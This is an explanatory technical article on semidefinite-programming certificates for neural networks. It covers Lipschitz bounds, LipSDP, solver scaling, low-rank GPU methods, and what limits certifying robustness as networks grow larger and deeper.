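# Can semidefinite certificates reach frontier-scale AI models?

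## What does a semidefinite certificate prove about a neural network?

A semidefinite certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network, or a larger system containing one, has a stated property. For example, it can prove that the output cannot change faster than a given rate when the input changes. The proof is a set of numbers for which a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Researchers in control theory and machine learning have computed such certificates for image classifiers and controllers far smaller than frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

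A neural network computes its output in layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each resulting number. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the training data, but ordinary training does not limit how strongly the network reacts to a small change in its input. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, wrote that engineers hardly used neural networks in medical devices or autonomous driving partly because an imperceptible change to the input can deceive them.

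The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network $f$ can magnify a change in its input. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y,$$

where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. For a single weight matrix the constant is easy to compute: it is the matrix's spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. For a deep network exact computation is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, gives an exact algorithm for networks made of straight-line pieces. It splits the input space into regions on which the network is linear, and its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Most work therefore aims at a guaranteed upper bound on the constant, and semidefinite certificates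 supply one.

### Positive semidefinite matrices and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix $M$ turns any vector $z$ into a single number, $z^\top M z$, which is a sum of squares and products of the vector's entries. The matrix is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if that number is never negative. This is the same as having no negative eigenvalue. Take

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

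For a vector with entries $a$ and $b$, the left-hand matrix gives $2a^2 - 2ab + b^2 = a^2 + (a-b)^2$, a sum of squares, so it is positive semidefinite. The right-hand matrix gives $a^2 + 4ab + b^2$, which equals $-2$ at $a=1$, $b=-1$, so it is not positive semidefinite.

In a linear matrix inequality (LMI) some entries of the matrix are unknown, or depend linearly on unknowns, and the task is to choose the unknowns so that the matrix becomes positive semidefinite. For instance,

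$$\begin{bmatrix} s & t \\ t & 1 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0$$

holds exactly when $s \ge t^2$. The unknowns enter the matrix linearly, yet the inequality describes the region above a parabola. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear expression in the unknowns subject to inequalities of this kind. Minimising $s - 2t$ over the region above gives $-1$, at $s = t = 1$. Such regions are convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one.

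### Replacing the activation function by an inequality

Weight matrices are linear and fit into this framework at once. Activation functions do not, and the method replaces each of them by a quadratic inequality that it always satisfies. Take two different inputs to one neuron, and let $p$ be the difference between them and $q$ the difference between the two outputs. If the slope of the activation function always lies between 0 and 1, then $q$ never has the opposite sign to $p$ and is never larger in size, so

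$$q\,(p-q) \ge 0.$$

This is a quadratic constraint, and it holds for ReLU and for the S-shaped function tanh. The sigmoid function has a slope of at most 1/4, so it satisfies the stronger constraint $q\,(p/4-q)\ge 0$. More generally, a function with slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ satisfies $(q-\alpha p)(\beta p-q)\ge 0$. Slopes stay between 0 and 1 for 56% of the activation functions that *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) tabulates. GELU, which is common in language models, needs a negative $\alpha$ because it slopes slightly downwards for some negative inputs.

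The rest of the proof uses only the inequality, not the curve's exact shape, so its result holds for every activation function with slopes in the stated range. The method is therefore a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is a guaranteed bound on the answer to the original problem.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this replacement into a semidefinite program called LipSDP. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

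$$f(x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

and two inputs that differ by $d$. The biases cancel, so the inputs to the neurons differ by $W_1 d$. Let $q$ be the vector of differences between the neurons' outputs; the outputs of the whole network then differ by $W_2 q$. Each neuron $i$ contributes one quadratic constraint, $q_i\big((W_1 d)_i - q_i\big) \ge 0$. Give each constraint a weight $2\lambda_i$, where the number $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is the neuron's multiplier, and add them up. If $T$ is the diagonal matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal, the sum reads $2q^\top T(W_1 d - q) \ge 0$.

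Now suppose someone finds multipliers and a number $\rho$ such that, for every $d$ and every $q$,

$$\rho\|d\|^2 - \|W_2 q\|^2 \;\ge\; 2q^\top T(W_1 d - q).$$

The right-hand side is never negative for differences that can occur in the network, so neither is the left-hand side. Hence $\|W_2 q\|^2 \le \rho\|d\|^2$, and the Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{\rho}$. Moving everything to one side and collecting terms gives the LipSDP inequality:

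$$\begin{bmatrix} \rho I & -W_1^\top T \\ -T W_1 & 2T - W_2^\top W_2 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The weights are known, and $\rho$ and the multipliers enter linearly, so this is an LMI. Minimising $\rho$ subject to it is a semidefinite program. Deeper networks add one block of rows and columns per hidden layer. With two hidden layers, multiplier matrices $T_1$ and $T_2$, and a final weight matrix $W_3$, the inequality becomes

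$$\begin{bmatrix} \rho I & -W_1^\top T_1 & 0 \\ -T_1 W_1 & 2T_1 & -W_2^\top T_2 \\ 0 & -T_2 W_2 & 2T_2 - W_3^\top W_3 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The zeros appear because each layer interacts only with its neighbours.

The certificate is the list of numbers $\rho, \lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. Anyone with the weights can check it by computing the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, allowing for rounding error, without having to trust the program that found the numbers.

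### The absolute value as a worked example

The smallest instructive case is a network with two ReLU neurons that computes the absolute value:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

The network computes $|x|$, which has slope $1$ or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. $W_1$ is a column with entries $1$ and $-1$, $W_2$ is a row with entries $1$ and $1$, and the biases are zero.

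The oldest bound, which also takes the least computation, multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. It holds because a chain of steps cannot magnify a change by more than the product of each step's maximum magnification. Both matrices have norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2, twice the true value.

For LipSDP, give both neurons the same multiplier $\lambda$. Written out in the scalar $d$ and the two output differences $q_1$ and $q_2$, the inequality demands that

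$$\rho d^2 - (q_1+q_2)^2 - 2\lambda q_1(d-q_1) - 2\lambda q_2(-d-q_2) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Rearranging the left-hand side gives

$$\lambda(q_1-q_2-d)^2 + (\rho-\lambda)d^2 + (\lambda-1)(q_1+q_2)^2.$$

This is never negative exactly when $\lambda \ge 1$ and $\rho \ge \lambda$. The smallest admissible value is $\rho = 1$, with $\lambda = 1$, and the matrix is then

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

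with eigenvalues 3, 0 and 0. The certified bound is $\sqrt{1} = 1$, the true value.

Other choices of the unknowns give valid but worse bounds, such as $\sqrt{2}$ for $\lambda = \rho = 2$. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the norm product comes from one feasible choice of the LipSDP unknowns. In this example, that choice is $\lambda = 2$ and $\rho = 4$. The LipSDP bound is therefore never worse than the norm product if the solver reaches the minimum.

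Syed and Hu also explain where the factor of 2 comes from. The norm product is a valid bound for any activation function that never magnifies a change, including functions that slope downwards. If the network in the example keeps its weights but uses the absolute value, whose slopes run from $-1$ to $1$, instead of ReLU, it computes $2|x|$ and its Lipschitz constant is 2. The norm product must be at least 2 to cover this network. The quadratic constraint excludes it by requiring each neuron's output to move in the same direction as its input or not at all.

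### Three properties and the certified radius

Researchers mostly use semidefinite certificates to prove that a network has a global Lipschitz bound, that its predicted class stays the same within a ball around a given input, or that a feedback loop containing it is stable. The global bound is the most general of these because it covers every pair of inputs and leads to the other two guarantees.

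For a classifier, the step from a Lipschitz bound to a guarantee about one input is short. The network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin $m(x)$ is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Suppose that $L$ bounds the Lipschitz constant and that someone adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input. The vector of scores then moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The gap between any two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance, and it shrinks most when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

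$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If the top scores are 4.0 and 1.2 and the bound is $L = 2$, the radius is $2.8/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.99. If the bound for the same network is $L = 10$, the radius is about 0.2. A classifier's certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

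The radius depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves a general version in which the factor $\sqrt{2}$ becomes $2^{1-1/p}$ for the $p$-norm, with the Lipschitz constant measured in the same norm. Converting a Euclidean guarantee into another norm can make the radius much smaller. An attacker who may change each of the 784 pixels of a small image by up to $\epsilon$ can move the image a Euclidean distance of $28\epsilon$, so a Euclidean radius of 0.99 protects against changes of only about 0.035 per pixel.

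When a network controls a machine in a feedback loop, it takes the machine's state as input and outputs a command that changes the next state. The network's Lipschitz constant $L$ bounds its gain, the factor by which it can amplify a disturbance. If the rest of the loop amplifies by at most $g$ and $gL < 1$, a disturbance shrinks on every trip round the loop and dies out. Control engineers also have more precise conditions, many stated as integral quadratic constraints, which apply the same kind of inequality to whole signals over time.

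None of these properties implies that the network's answers are right. For example, a network that returns the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, whether or not those outputs are right.

### Soundness and tightness

A bound is sound if it is never below the true value. It is tight if it is close to the true value, and loose, or conservative, if it is far above. The norm product for $|x|$ is sound but loose. Estimates from sampling can fall below the true value. For example, a method called CLEVER samples the network's slope at points near an input and extrapolates to the steepest slope. Luo and colleagues note that this gives tighter values but no formal certificate, since the samples can miss the steepest point.

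LipSDP is sound only if its quadratic constraints are true, and in one variant they were not. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. One has a multiplier for each neuron, one has a single multiplier for each layer, and the most accurate adds multipliers for pairs of neurons, on the assumption that the slope condition also holds between two neurons with the same activation function. Pauli and colleagues disproved this last version. They built a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows the cosine curve and so has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. With a suitable pair multiplier, the matrix inequality held for arbitrarily small $\rho$, which would imply that the network's output barely changes with its input. They traced the error to the pair constraint, which fails in their ReLU example. There, the inputs of two neurons change by 1.5 and 1 while the outputs change by 0 and 1,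 so the neuron with the larger input change has the smaller output change. The theorem holds when $T$ is diagonal, and later work uses that form.

A sound certificate can still be loose. Flip one sign in the worked example:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x.$$

The true constant is again 1, but LipSDP cannot certify a bound below 2. It uses only the fact that the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, so its bound must also hold for $\varphi(z) = z$, and with that activation the same weights compute $2x$.

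The example also bears on the evidence that LipSDP's bounds are tight. On networks with five hidden layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, Fazlyab and colleagues obtained smaller upper bounds than two competing methods did. They reported that these bounds almost matched the true constant, using the norm of the product of all the weight matrices as a lower limit on it. For the network above, that norm is 2, while the true constant is 1. The norm is a valid lower limit on the true constant when some input puts every neuron at slope 1 at once, which no input does in this network. The norm is always a lower limit on LipSDP's own bound. The MNIST result therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the best its constraints allow, but it is weaker evidence that LipSDP came close to the true constant.

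Narrower slope ranges can tighten the bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) generalises the LipSDP inequality so that each neuron can have its own slope limits. If the inputs of interest are all positive, the first neuron in the sign-flipped example has slope exactly 1 and the second exactly 0, and the certified bound can be made arbitrarily close to 1. However, the certificate then covers only those inputs.

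### Measures of size

Reports on neural networks usually give size as the number of parameters, meaning all weights and biases. The size of the LipSDP matrix depends on the number of activations, the neuron outputs that the network produces for one input. The two counts can differ widely. One of the MNIST classifiers that Fazlyab and colleagues tested had 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 neurons, and 10 output classes. Its sizes are as follows.

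| Measure | Meaning | Value for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | weights and biases | 84,780 |
| Activations | hidden neuron outputs for one input | 170 |
| Layer width | neurons in a layer | 100 at the widest |
| Multipliers | unknowns $\lambda$ in the inequality | 170 (one per neuron) or 3 (one per layer) |

The LipSDP matrix for this network has $784 + 170 = 954$ rows. Using one multiplier per layer reduces the number of unknowns and loosens the bound, but the matrix stays the same size.

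A convolutional network applies one small set of weights at every position of an image, so it can have more activations than parameters. A 3-by-3 filter has 10 parameters but produces 784 activations on a 28-by-28 image if the edges are padded. LipSDP can handle such a network only after unrolling it into an ordinary one, with a separate neuron for each position.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes how LipSDP searches for all multipliers at once through one large matrix constraint, whereas ECLipsE works through the layers in turn. In a layer-by-layer method, the widest layer sets the size of the largest step. The computation needed to solve a constraint grows much faster than its matrix, so this difference determines which networks can feasibly be certified.

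### Certifying after training or by design

Everything so far takes the weights as given. Post-hoc certification means proving a property of a network after it was trained without regard to the proof. It applies to existing networks, but their weights may not allow any useful bound to hold.

Pauli and colleagues instead imposed the LipSDP inequality during training. The inequality is linear in the multipliers when the weights are fixed. For activation functions whose minimum slope is 0, it can be rearranged to be linear in the weights when the multipliers are fixed. Their procedure alternates between ordinary training steps and a semidefinite program that returns nearby weights satisfying a chosen bound. The bound holds for those weights throughout training, but every round requires solving a semidefinite program, and the network generally fits the data less well as the chosen bound gets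 smaller.

Certification by design restricts the architecture so that every setting of its weights satisfies the inequality. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* factors the LipSDP matrix into triangular and block-diagonal parts and constructs the weights so that each diagonal block is positive semidefinite, which makes the whole matrix positive semidefinite.

The restriction can exclude useful networks. Luo and colleagues warn that such architectures may be less flexible or need more resources to represent the same function. For example, a crude rule that every layer must have norm at most 1 forbids the two-neuron network for $|x|$, although the function it computes has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Splittgerber cites proofs that ReLU networks constrained layer by layer cannot approximate certain functions at all. For this reason, Splittgerber extends exact computation to other activation functions,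 such as GroupSort, which sorts the neuron inputs in small groups.

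## Why is the computation so expensive, and what have better solvers gained?

A certificate is a short list of multipliers, usually at most a few per neuron. Finding multipliers that work takes a lot of computation because a general-purpose solver tracks every pair of activations in the network.

It is easiest to see why the computation is so demanding in a semidefinite program that Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang proposed in 2018. It certifies a classifier's answer for all small perturbations of one input. Let $x$ be the list of all $n$ activations, including the input pixels, and let $z$ be the same list with a 1 in front. The unknown is a symmetric matrix $P$ that stands for $zz^\top$, so its entries represent the activations and the products of all pairs of them. The conditions that define a ReLU neuron are linear in these entries. Requiring $P = zz^\top$ would make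 the problem as hard as the original, so the relaxation replaces that equality with the weaker requirement that $P$ be positive semidefinite. The solver then looks for the $P$ that most favours a wrong class. If that class still scores lower than the correct one, no permitted perturbation can make it win.

### What an interior-point solver stores and factorises

Interior-point methods are the standard way to solve semidefinite programs. They start from a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive and move through the inside of the permitted region towards the optimum. To find each step, the solver sets up a system of linear equations and factorises its matrix.

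The matrix $P$ has about $n^2/2$ distinct entries. A solver that treats each of them as a separate unknown must solve a linear system with about $n^2/2$ rows, whose symmetric matrix has about $n^4/8$ distinct entries. Cholesky factorisation rewrites that matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose. The number of operations this takes is on the order of the cube of the number of rows, so the time grows as $n^6$. Doubling the number of activations multiplies the memory by 16 and the time by 64.

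*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gave these orders of growth and estimated the memory for 10,000 activations at about 10 petabytes. The count above gives the same figure, since $n^4/8$ entries at 8 bytes each take $n^4$ bytes, or $10^{16}$ bytes for $n = 10{,}000$.

These orders assume a solver that ignores the problem's structure. By the same formula, a network with 1,000 activations would need a terabyte of memory, yet an interior-point solver handled networks of about that size in 25 minutes on a four-core processor. Solvers can usually eliminate the entries of $P$ and keep one equation per constraint, and in the 2018 program the number of constraints grows only in proportion to $n$. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the computation at order $n^3$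 per iteration. This advantage disappears when researchers tighten the relaxation with a constraint for every pair of activations, because the number of constraints then grows as $n^2$, like the number of entries in $P$.

The LipSDP matrix also grows with the number of activations, and Syed and Hu call the program's scalability problems severe for the deep and wide networks used in practice.

### A solver built from passes through the network

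Dathathri and colleagues avoided both the factorisation and the storage of $P$ by searching for the multipliers directly. In optimisation terms, they solved the dual problem. Their method starts from the same description of the network. For a ReLU neuron with input $s$ and output $t$, three inequalities hold:

$$t \ge 0, \qquad t \ge s, \qquad t\,(t-s) \le 0.$$

Together they force $t = \max(s,0)$. Bound propagation, which takes little compute, passes upper and lower limits through the layers to give bounds $l \le t \le u$. These imply a further inequality, $(t-l)(u-t) \ge 0$.

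Let $\varphi(x)$ be the score of one wrong class minus the score of the right class. The aim is to prove that $\varphi$ stays below zero. As in LipSDP, weight each inequality with a non-negative multiplier and add the resulting non-negative terms to $\varphi$. Every term is constant, linear or quadratic in the activations, so the sum has the form

$$\varphi(x) \;\le\; c(\lambda) + \tfrac12\, z^\top M(\lambda)\, z,$$

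where $\lambda$ collects the multipliers and both $c$ and $M$ depend linearly on them.

The next step is to bound the quadratic part. After rescaling, every activation lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $z_i^2 \le 1$. Let $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $\kappa_i \ge 0$. If $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M(\lambda)$ is positive semidefinite, then $z^\top M(\lambda) z \le \sum_i \kappa_i z_i^2 \le \sum_i \kappa_i$, which proves that $\varphi(x) \le c(\lambda) + \tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i$.

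If the matrix is not positive semidefinite, a simple repair is available. Let $e$ be its smallest eigenvalue. When $e$ is negative, adding $-e$ to every $\kappa_i$ raises all eigenvalues by the same amount and makes the smallest one zero. Hence, for any non-negative $\lambda$ and $\kappa$,

$$\varphi(x) \;\le\; c(\lambda) + \tfrac12 \sum_{i=0}^{n} \big(\kappa_i + \max(0,-e)\big).$$

An eigenvalue replaces the semidefinite constraint. The search can use any non-negative numbers, and every step yields a valid bound, provided that $e$ is exact, so the user can stop as soon as the bound falls below zero. An interior-point method may not produce a usable bound until it is close to the optimum.

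The program finds $e$ with the Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method that needs only the matrix's products with a series of vectors, so the program never has to store the matrix itself. Each product is a combination of first and second derivatives of the quadratic expression above. Machine-learning software computes it by running forwards and backwards through the network, which takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary training pass. Storage grows in proportion to $n$ times the number of Lanczos iterations. One of the team's tests used 200 iterations.

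Lanczos also returns the eigenvector for $e$. Holding this vector fixed, the program differentiates the bound with respect to the multipliers, moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the bound, and sets any negative multiplier to zero. The team repeated these steps 15,000 times for small fully connected networks and up to 150,000 times for convolutional ones.

### The results of 2020 and their limit

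The main tests used two convolutional architectures. CNN-A had about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations, and CNN-B had about 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. The team trained the networks partly or wholly on adversarially perturbed images, a common way to make networks more robust to such changes, but did nothing to make them easier to certify. The images came from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, perturbations could change every pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

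The baseline was linear programming, which replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities only. An attack that searches for a harmful perturbation gave an upper limit on how many images could be certified, since no method can certify an image on which the attack succeeds.

| Network and data | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified, semidefinite | Certified, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
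| CNN-A, MNIST | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CNN-A, CIFAR-10 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

One verification problem took up to about 15 minutes for a fully connected network and 3 hours for a convolutional one on a single P100 graphics processor. Certifying a whole test set therefore takes a lot of computation.

The method also certified a property that linear programming cannot express without a further relaxation. It bounded the squared error of an image generator with about 10,000 activations under perturbations to the generator's internal code. The guarantees covered perturbations roughly 50 times as large as simple interval bounds could, and each run took up to 7 hours.

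Memory that grows linearly would in principle let the search run on very large networks, but Dathathri and colleagues reported that the bounds became looser as networks grew. For CNN-A trained entirely on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower than accuracy under attack. The gap was 31 points for CNN-B, trained the same way, and wider still in preliminary experiments on larger networks.

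A better search would not necessarily close this gap. For ten MNIST examples on a small network, an interior-point solver could find the exact optimum. The first-order method missed that optimum by 0.10 on average, while the optimum was 0.80 above the worst case that the attack found, so most of the looseness came from the relaxation. This comparison was not possible for the convolutional networks, so the cause of their larger gap remained unknown.

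Researchers have since applied the idea to Lipschitz bounds. EP-LipSDP rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that this reformulation keeps LipSDP's optimal bound. According to *ECLipsE* (2024), these eigenvalue methods run in ordinary machine-learning frameworks like PyTorch. Other researchers have split the certificate by layer or, as in SDP-CROWN, combined semidefinite bounds with bound propagation. Still others have kept the large matrix but stored it in compressed form.

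### Low-rank factorisation and graphics processors

Even without a factorisation, storing a large $n \times n$ matrix can take more memory than a graphics processor has. Han, Lin and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU* that a matrix with 100,000 rows takes 75 gigabytes and one with 500,000 rows takes 1,863 gigabytes. The H100 graphics processor they used has 80 gigabytes of memory.

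Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro proposed a way round this in 2003. They wrote the unknown matrix as $X = RR^\top$, where $R$ has $n$ rows but only a few columns. Such a product is automatically positive semidefinite, because $z^\top RR^\top z = \|R^\top z\|^2$. With 100,000 rows and 20 columns, $R$ takes up 16 megabytes. But the problem is no longer convex, so the search can stop at a local optimum that is not the best one.

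A program with $m$ equality constraints that has an optimal solution also has one with at most $r$ columns, where $r(r+1)/2 \le m$. For 170 million constraints, this bound is about 18,000 columns, far too many to store. Another theorem shows that on the order of $\log m$ columns are enough for a good approximate solution, and cuLoRADS, the solver of Han and colleagues, starts with a number of that order.

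Moving an existing solver to a graphics processor without other changes made it slower, because it handled each constraint as a separate small task and spent its time launching them. Han and colleagues merged the constraints into one large sparse matrix and computed only the entries of $RR^\top$ that the constraints or objective use. Memory then depends on the number of non-zero coefficients in the problem and the size of $R$, instead of on $n^2$.

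The resulting solver solved a program with a matrix of 170 million rows and 170 million constraints in under 160 seconds. *cuHALLaR* (2025) describes a similar solver that reached about 8 million rows and 300 million constraints at a relative precision of $10^{-5}$. That solver took 142 seconds on a problem with more than 8 million rows and columns. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) lists a third solver, ALORA.

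These sizes are hundreds or thousands of times the activation counts of the networks in the table, but the problems are much easier. The largest was MaxCut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each of its constraints fixes one diagonal entry of the matrix at 1, and the objective uses one entry per edge. In a fully connected network, the constraint for a single neuron involves that neuron's product with every neuron in the previous layer. The number of coefficients therefore grows with the number of weights, and convolutional weights count again at every position in the image.

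A more serious difference is that a fast approximate answer is enough for many uses of MaxCut but would not certify a network. In the relaxed verification problem, any permitted matrix $RR^\top$ gives a value at or below the maximum, whereas a proof requires a value at or above it. The proof comes from the multipliers, together with a check that the matrix they define has no negative eigenvalue. In cuLoRADS, this check is the only part of the iteration that runs on the CPU, because no fast GPU version was available. The check is so slow on large problems that Han and colleagues often prefer a stopping rule that leaves it out.

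Low-rank solvers can still produce certificates. In 2023, Chiu and Zhang applied the factorisation to the 2018 relaxation. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues explain that the multipliers at a solution of the resulting program are unique as long as no neuron's input is exactly zero. They can then be found by solving a system of linear equations, and one eigenvalue computation shows whether the solution is the true optimum.

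### A tighter relaxation on very small networks

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues extended the approach to a tighter program in August 2026. They write each neuron's input as the difference of two non-negative numbers, at least one of which is zero. Products of non-negative numbers are non-negative, so every entry of the unknown matrix must be too. A matrix that also has no negative eigenvalue is called doubly non-negative. Earlier work by Brown and colleagues found that leaving out these extra conditions produced relative errors of between $10^2$ and $10^4$ in the bound.

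The solver uses a factor $R$ with just two columns. On 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, its bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the 2018 relaxation's bounds were clearly looser. In further tests on networks of varying width and depth, the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column solver found that relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. The 2018 relaxation became steadily looser as the networks grew.

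The team compared running times on an artificial network with $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons and every weight set to 1. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at $k = 11$, or 121 hidden neurons. The factorised version's running time grew far more slowly.

That comparison leaves out the certificate. Because of the non-negativity conditions, the multipliers are not unique, so the set that the solver returns may fail the eigenvalue test even when the solution is optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid multipliers for a set that passes, and this search is itself a semidefinite program of the original size. They solved it with an interior-point method, which timed out in 0.075% of queries even though the bound was correct. The search can stop at the first set that passes, so a method that needs less computation may exist, but they left that to future work. Their networks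 had random weights, and it is unknown whether the relaxation stays exact for large trained networks.

### One program for all classes

A classifier with 100 classes has 99 possible wrong answers, and the usual method solves a separate semidefinite program for each. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, July 2026) combines these into a single program that finds the worst combination of class and perturbation. It adds one variable per wrong class to indicate which class the worst perturbation would produce.

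Boyer and colleagues also shrink the program. They use bound propagation to find neurons that stay at zero for every permitted perturbation, and drop those neurons. Other neurons are always active, so each can be replaced by a linear function of earlier neurons. This substitution creates products between neurons in distant layers, which the program does not represent, so Boyer and colleagues bound those products with linear inequalities. The smaller program is faster to solve but somewhat less tight.

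They compared the method with the layer-based program of Batten and colleagues (2021) and a version by Lan and colleagues (2022) that adds constraints. Both of these programs treat the classes separately. All three methods used the interior-point solver MOSEK on a machine with 64 processor cores and 264 gigabytes of memory. The 9x100 and 9x200 networks have nine layers of up to 100 and 200 neurons, respectively, and classify MNIST digits. FCNNA classifies CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. Each cell gives the number of correctly classified images that the method certified and the average time per image.

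| Network | Single program | Separate, extra constraints | Separate, layer-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x100 | 25 of 96; 98 min | 41 of 96; 62 min | 41 of 96; 9 min |
| 9x200 | 71 of 100; 84 min | 56 of 100; 3.4 h | 56 of 100; 15 min |
| FCNNA | 121 of 139; 35 min | 26 h for one image | 20 h for one image |

The single program has a clear advantage with 100 classes, but its results with ten are mixed. On 9x100 it was slower than both alternatives and certified fewer images, partly because the substitution of active neurons loosened the bound. On 9x200 it certified the most images, since solving one program instead of nine left room for many more tightening constraints. The CIFAR-100 result needs some care because the network classified only 139 of the 1,000 test images correctly and the perturbations were limited to 0.001 per pixel.

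Six years after the first-order method, applying the tightest of these programs to networks with fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons still took over an hour per image on a well-equipped machine. Boyer and colleagues identify computation time on large networks as the bottleneck and suggest specialised solvers as the next step.

### Depth can make the program itself unstable

Even a fast interior-point solver needs the program to have an interior, meaning at least one permitted matrix $P$ whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that this interior tends to disappear as networks get deeper.

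Researchers trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels and computed the largest possible value of the smallest eigenvalue of $P$. They used 512-bit numbers, eight times the usual length, to limit rounding error. For MNIST, this value averaged about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with two layers and $3.5 \times 10^{-9}$ with eight. From ten layers on, it was zero to within numerical error. The solver finished 98% of the problems with eight layers, 18% with ten and none with sixteen. The sixteen-layer networks had only 320 hidden neurons, so the solver failed because of their depth rather than their size.

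One cause is a neuron that stays at zero for every permitted input. Its square is an entry on the diagonal of $P$, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot have only positive eigenvalues. Bound propagation finds some of these neurons but misses others, and one missed neuron is enough to cause the problem. Ueda and colleagues also proved that a neuron with very small weights and bias pushes the smallest eigenvalue towards zero.

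Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies, and the most effective was deleting the upper and lower limits on hidden-layer activations. On full-size MNIST images, this solved every problem with twelve layers and 66% of those with sixteen, while the two existing methods they tested solved none at either depth. The bounds became only slightly looser, and they concluded that the limits do more harm than good.

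The evidence conflicts on whether limits on hidden activations help. When Dathathri and colleagues used a better form of bound propagation to obtain the limits for one small network, certified accuracy rose from 83.0% to 91.2%. Ueda and colleagues could measure the loss of tightness only on problems that all the methods solved, a selection that favours shallow networks. The limits may well help in shallow networks but do harm in deep ones.

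Ueda and colleagues expect a missing interior to cause even more trouble for first-order methods. The bounds of Dathathri and colleagues would remain valid, because they hold for any non-negative multipliers, but the search for the best multipliers may not converge, since these may be extremely large or may not exist. The 2020 experiments on convolutional networks used only four layers and did not test this.

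### Checking a certificate, and the effect of rounding

Finding a certificate requires a smallest-eigenvalue computation, or something more demanding, at every step of a long search, while checking it requires only one such computation. On a large convolutional network, Dathathri and colleagues needed about 5 minutes for an exact eigendecomposition but only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos estimate. Over a search of 60,000 steps, the exact decompositions alone would take about 208 days. The team therefore used Lanczos during the search and one exact decomposition at the end.

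That last computation makes the result a proof. Lanczos approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so its estimate makes the matrix look closer to positive semidefinite than it is, and the resulting bound is too low. For one CIFAR-10 network, the error in the bound averaged 0.14, which was small compared with the average gap of 0.60 between the certified bound and the worst attack, but large enough to make an unproven case look proven.

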